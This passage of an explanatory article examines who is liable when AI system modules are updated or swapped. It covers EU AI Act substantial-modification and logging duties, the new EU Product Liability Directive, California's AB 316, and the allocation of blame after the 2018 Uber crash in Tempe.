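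Small changes can also add up. If the shop refuses customers whose estimated default risk is above 0.20 and lowers that limit by 0.01 each month, the limit will be 0.08 after a year, though no single step looks substantial. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic review of accumulated changes while leaving routine updates outside the regime. The think tank that published his paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. All three would benefit from lenient treatment of updates, but periodic reviews would add to their work.

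The definition works less well for chains of systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other suppliers' systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first supplier makes a planned update that improves its scores for elderly patients. The other systems may now receive scores unlike those they were tested on and perform worse, although nobody has substantially modified any of them.

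Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows that the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, which Schnurr described in June 2026 as still to come. But draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk cover connected and agentic systems that coordinate actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Selling the instalment agent as separate parts would therefore probably not keep it outside the rules.

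The Act also requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and possible substantial modifications (European Commission, *Article 12*). This duty starts on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 12 doesn't list a module's version as a required field, but a log without one probably couldn't reveal an unplanned swap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for at least six months, but a customer might well complain later than that.

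### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's duties are owed mainly to regulators. A person harmed by a faulty product in the EU can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It covers software, and the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

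The directive wouldn't help the customer with the broken gift, because Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid refund. Suppose instead that a company sells a home boiler with an agent that decides when to shut it down. An installer replaces the decision module, and the boiler overheats and starts a fire that damages a flat.

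If the boiler's maker authorised the new module, the maker is liable under Article 8 for a defect in the boiler. The module's author is also liable if a defect in the module made the boiler defective. The author can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that the boiler's design or instructions from the boiler's maker caused the defect. The installer wouldn't normally become a manufacturer just by fitting an authorised part.

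If the installer acted without the maker's authority, Article 8(2) treats the installer as a manufacturer if the swap was a substantial modification and the installer then supplied the boiler or put it into service. Under the directive, whether a change is substantial depends first on product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A module that raised the boiler's shutdown temperature would probably qualify, but one that only changed the colour of the display wouldn't.

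The installer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the swap didn't affect, such as a cracked valve. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a new provider takes on duties for the whole system. The boiler's original maker also remains liable for defects that were there when it sold the boiler.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms then have to settle their shares among themselves. A firm therefore gains much less by blaming another supplier, at least against the victim, and it can't exclude its liability by contract. If a court orders a firm to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, Article 10 makes the court presume that the product was defective, though the firm can try to rebut this. An integrator that never stored the module's version could also find it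 hard to prove that another part was at fault.

### A narrower rule in California

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

The rule doesn't make a person who replaces a module a provider or a manufacturer, and it doesn't require a new assessment. The person suing still has to establish a claim under other law, such as negligence. The rule stops defendants from blaming the software, but they can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. In a lawsuit over the refused refund, the shop couldn't blame the agent, but it could blame the integrator. The rule leaves most disputes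 among the suppliers to the courts.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018 shows how responsibility can be assigned when a machine's parts come from several firms. Within days, the president of Velodyne, which made the car's laser sensor, told reporters that the sensor could detect a pedestrian in the dark but didn't decide when to brake. The investigation later supported the claim about detection.

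Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash. The Yavapai County Attorney took over the case because of a possible conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened, and in March 2019 found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB faulted both the operator and Uber later that year, but it doesn't decide legal liability.

Prosecutors charged only one person, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

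Vasquez was supposed to watch the road and didn't, so she had a real share of the responsibility. But she hadn't chosen the one-second delay before emergency braking or written the software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Some months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control, and the term fits much of this outcome.

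Uber had assembled the system, set the delay and employed the operator, so one company held most of the roles that several firms might share in a refund agent. Even so, no criminal court examined Uber's design choices. The settlement kept the family's claims from reaching a civil trial. Its terms are confidential, so the public record doesn't show how much Uber paid or whether any supplier contributed.
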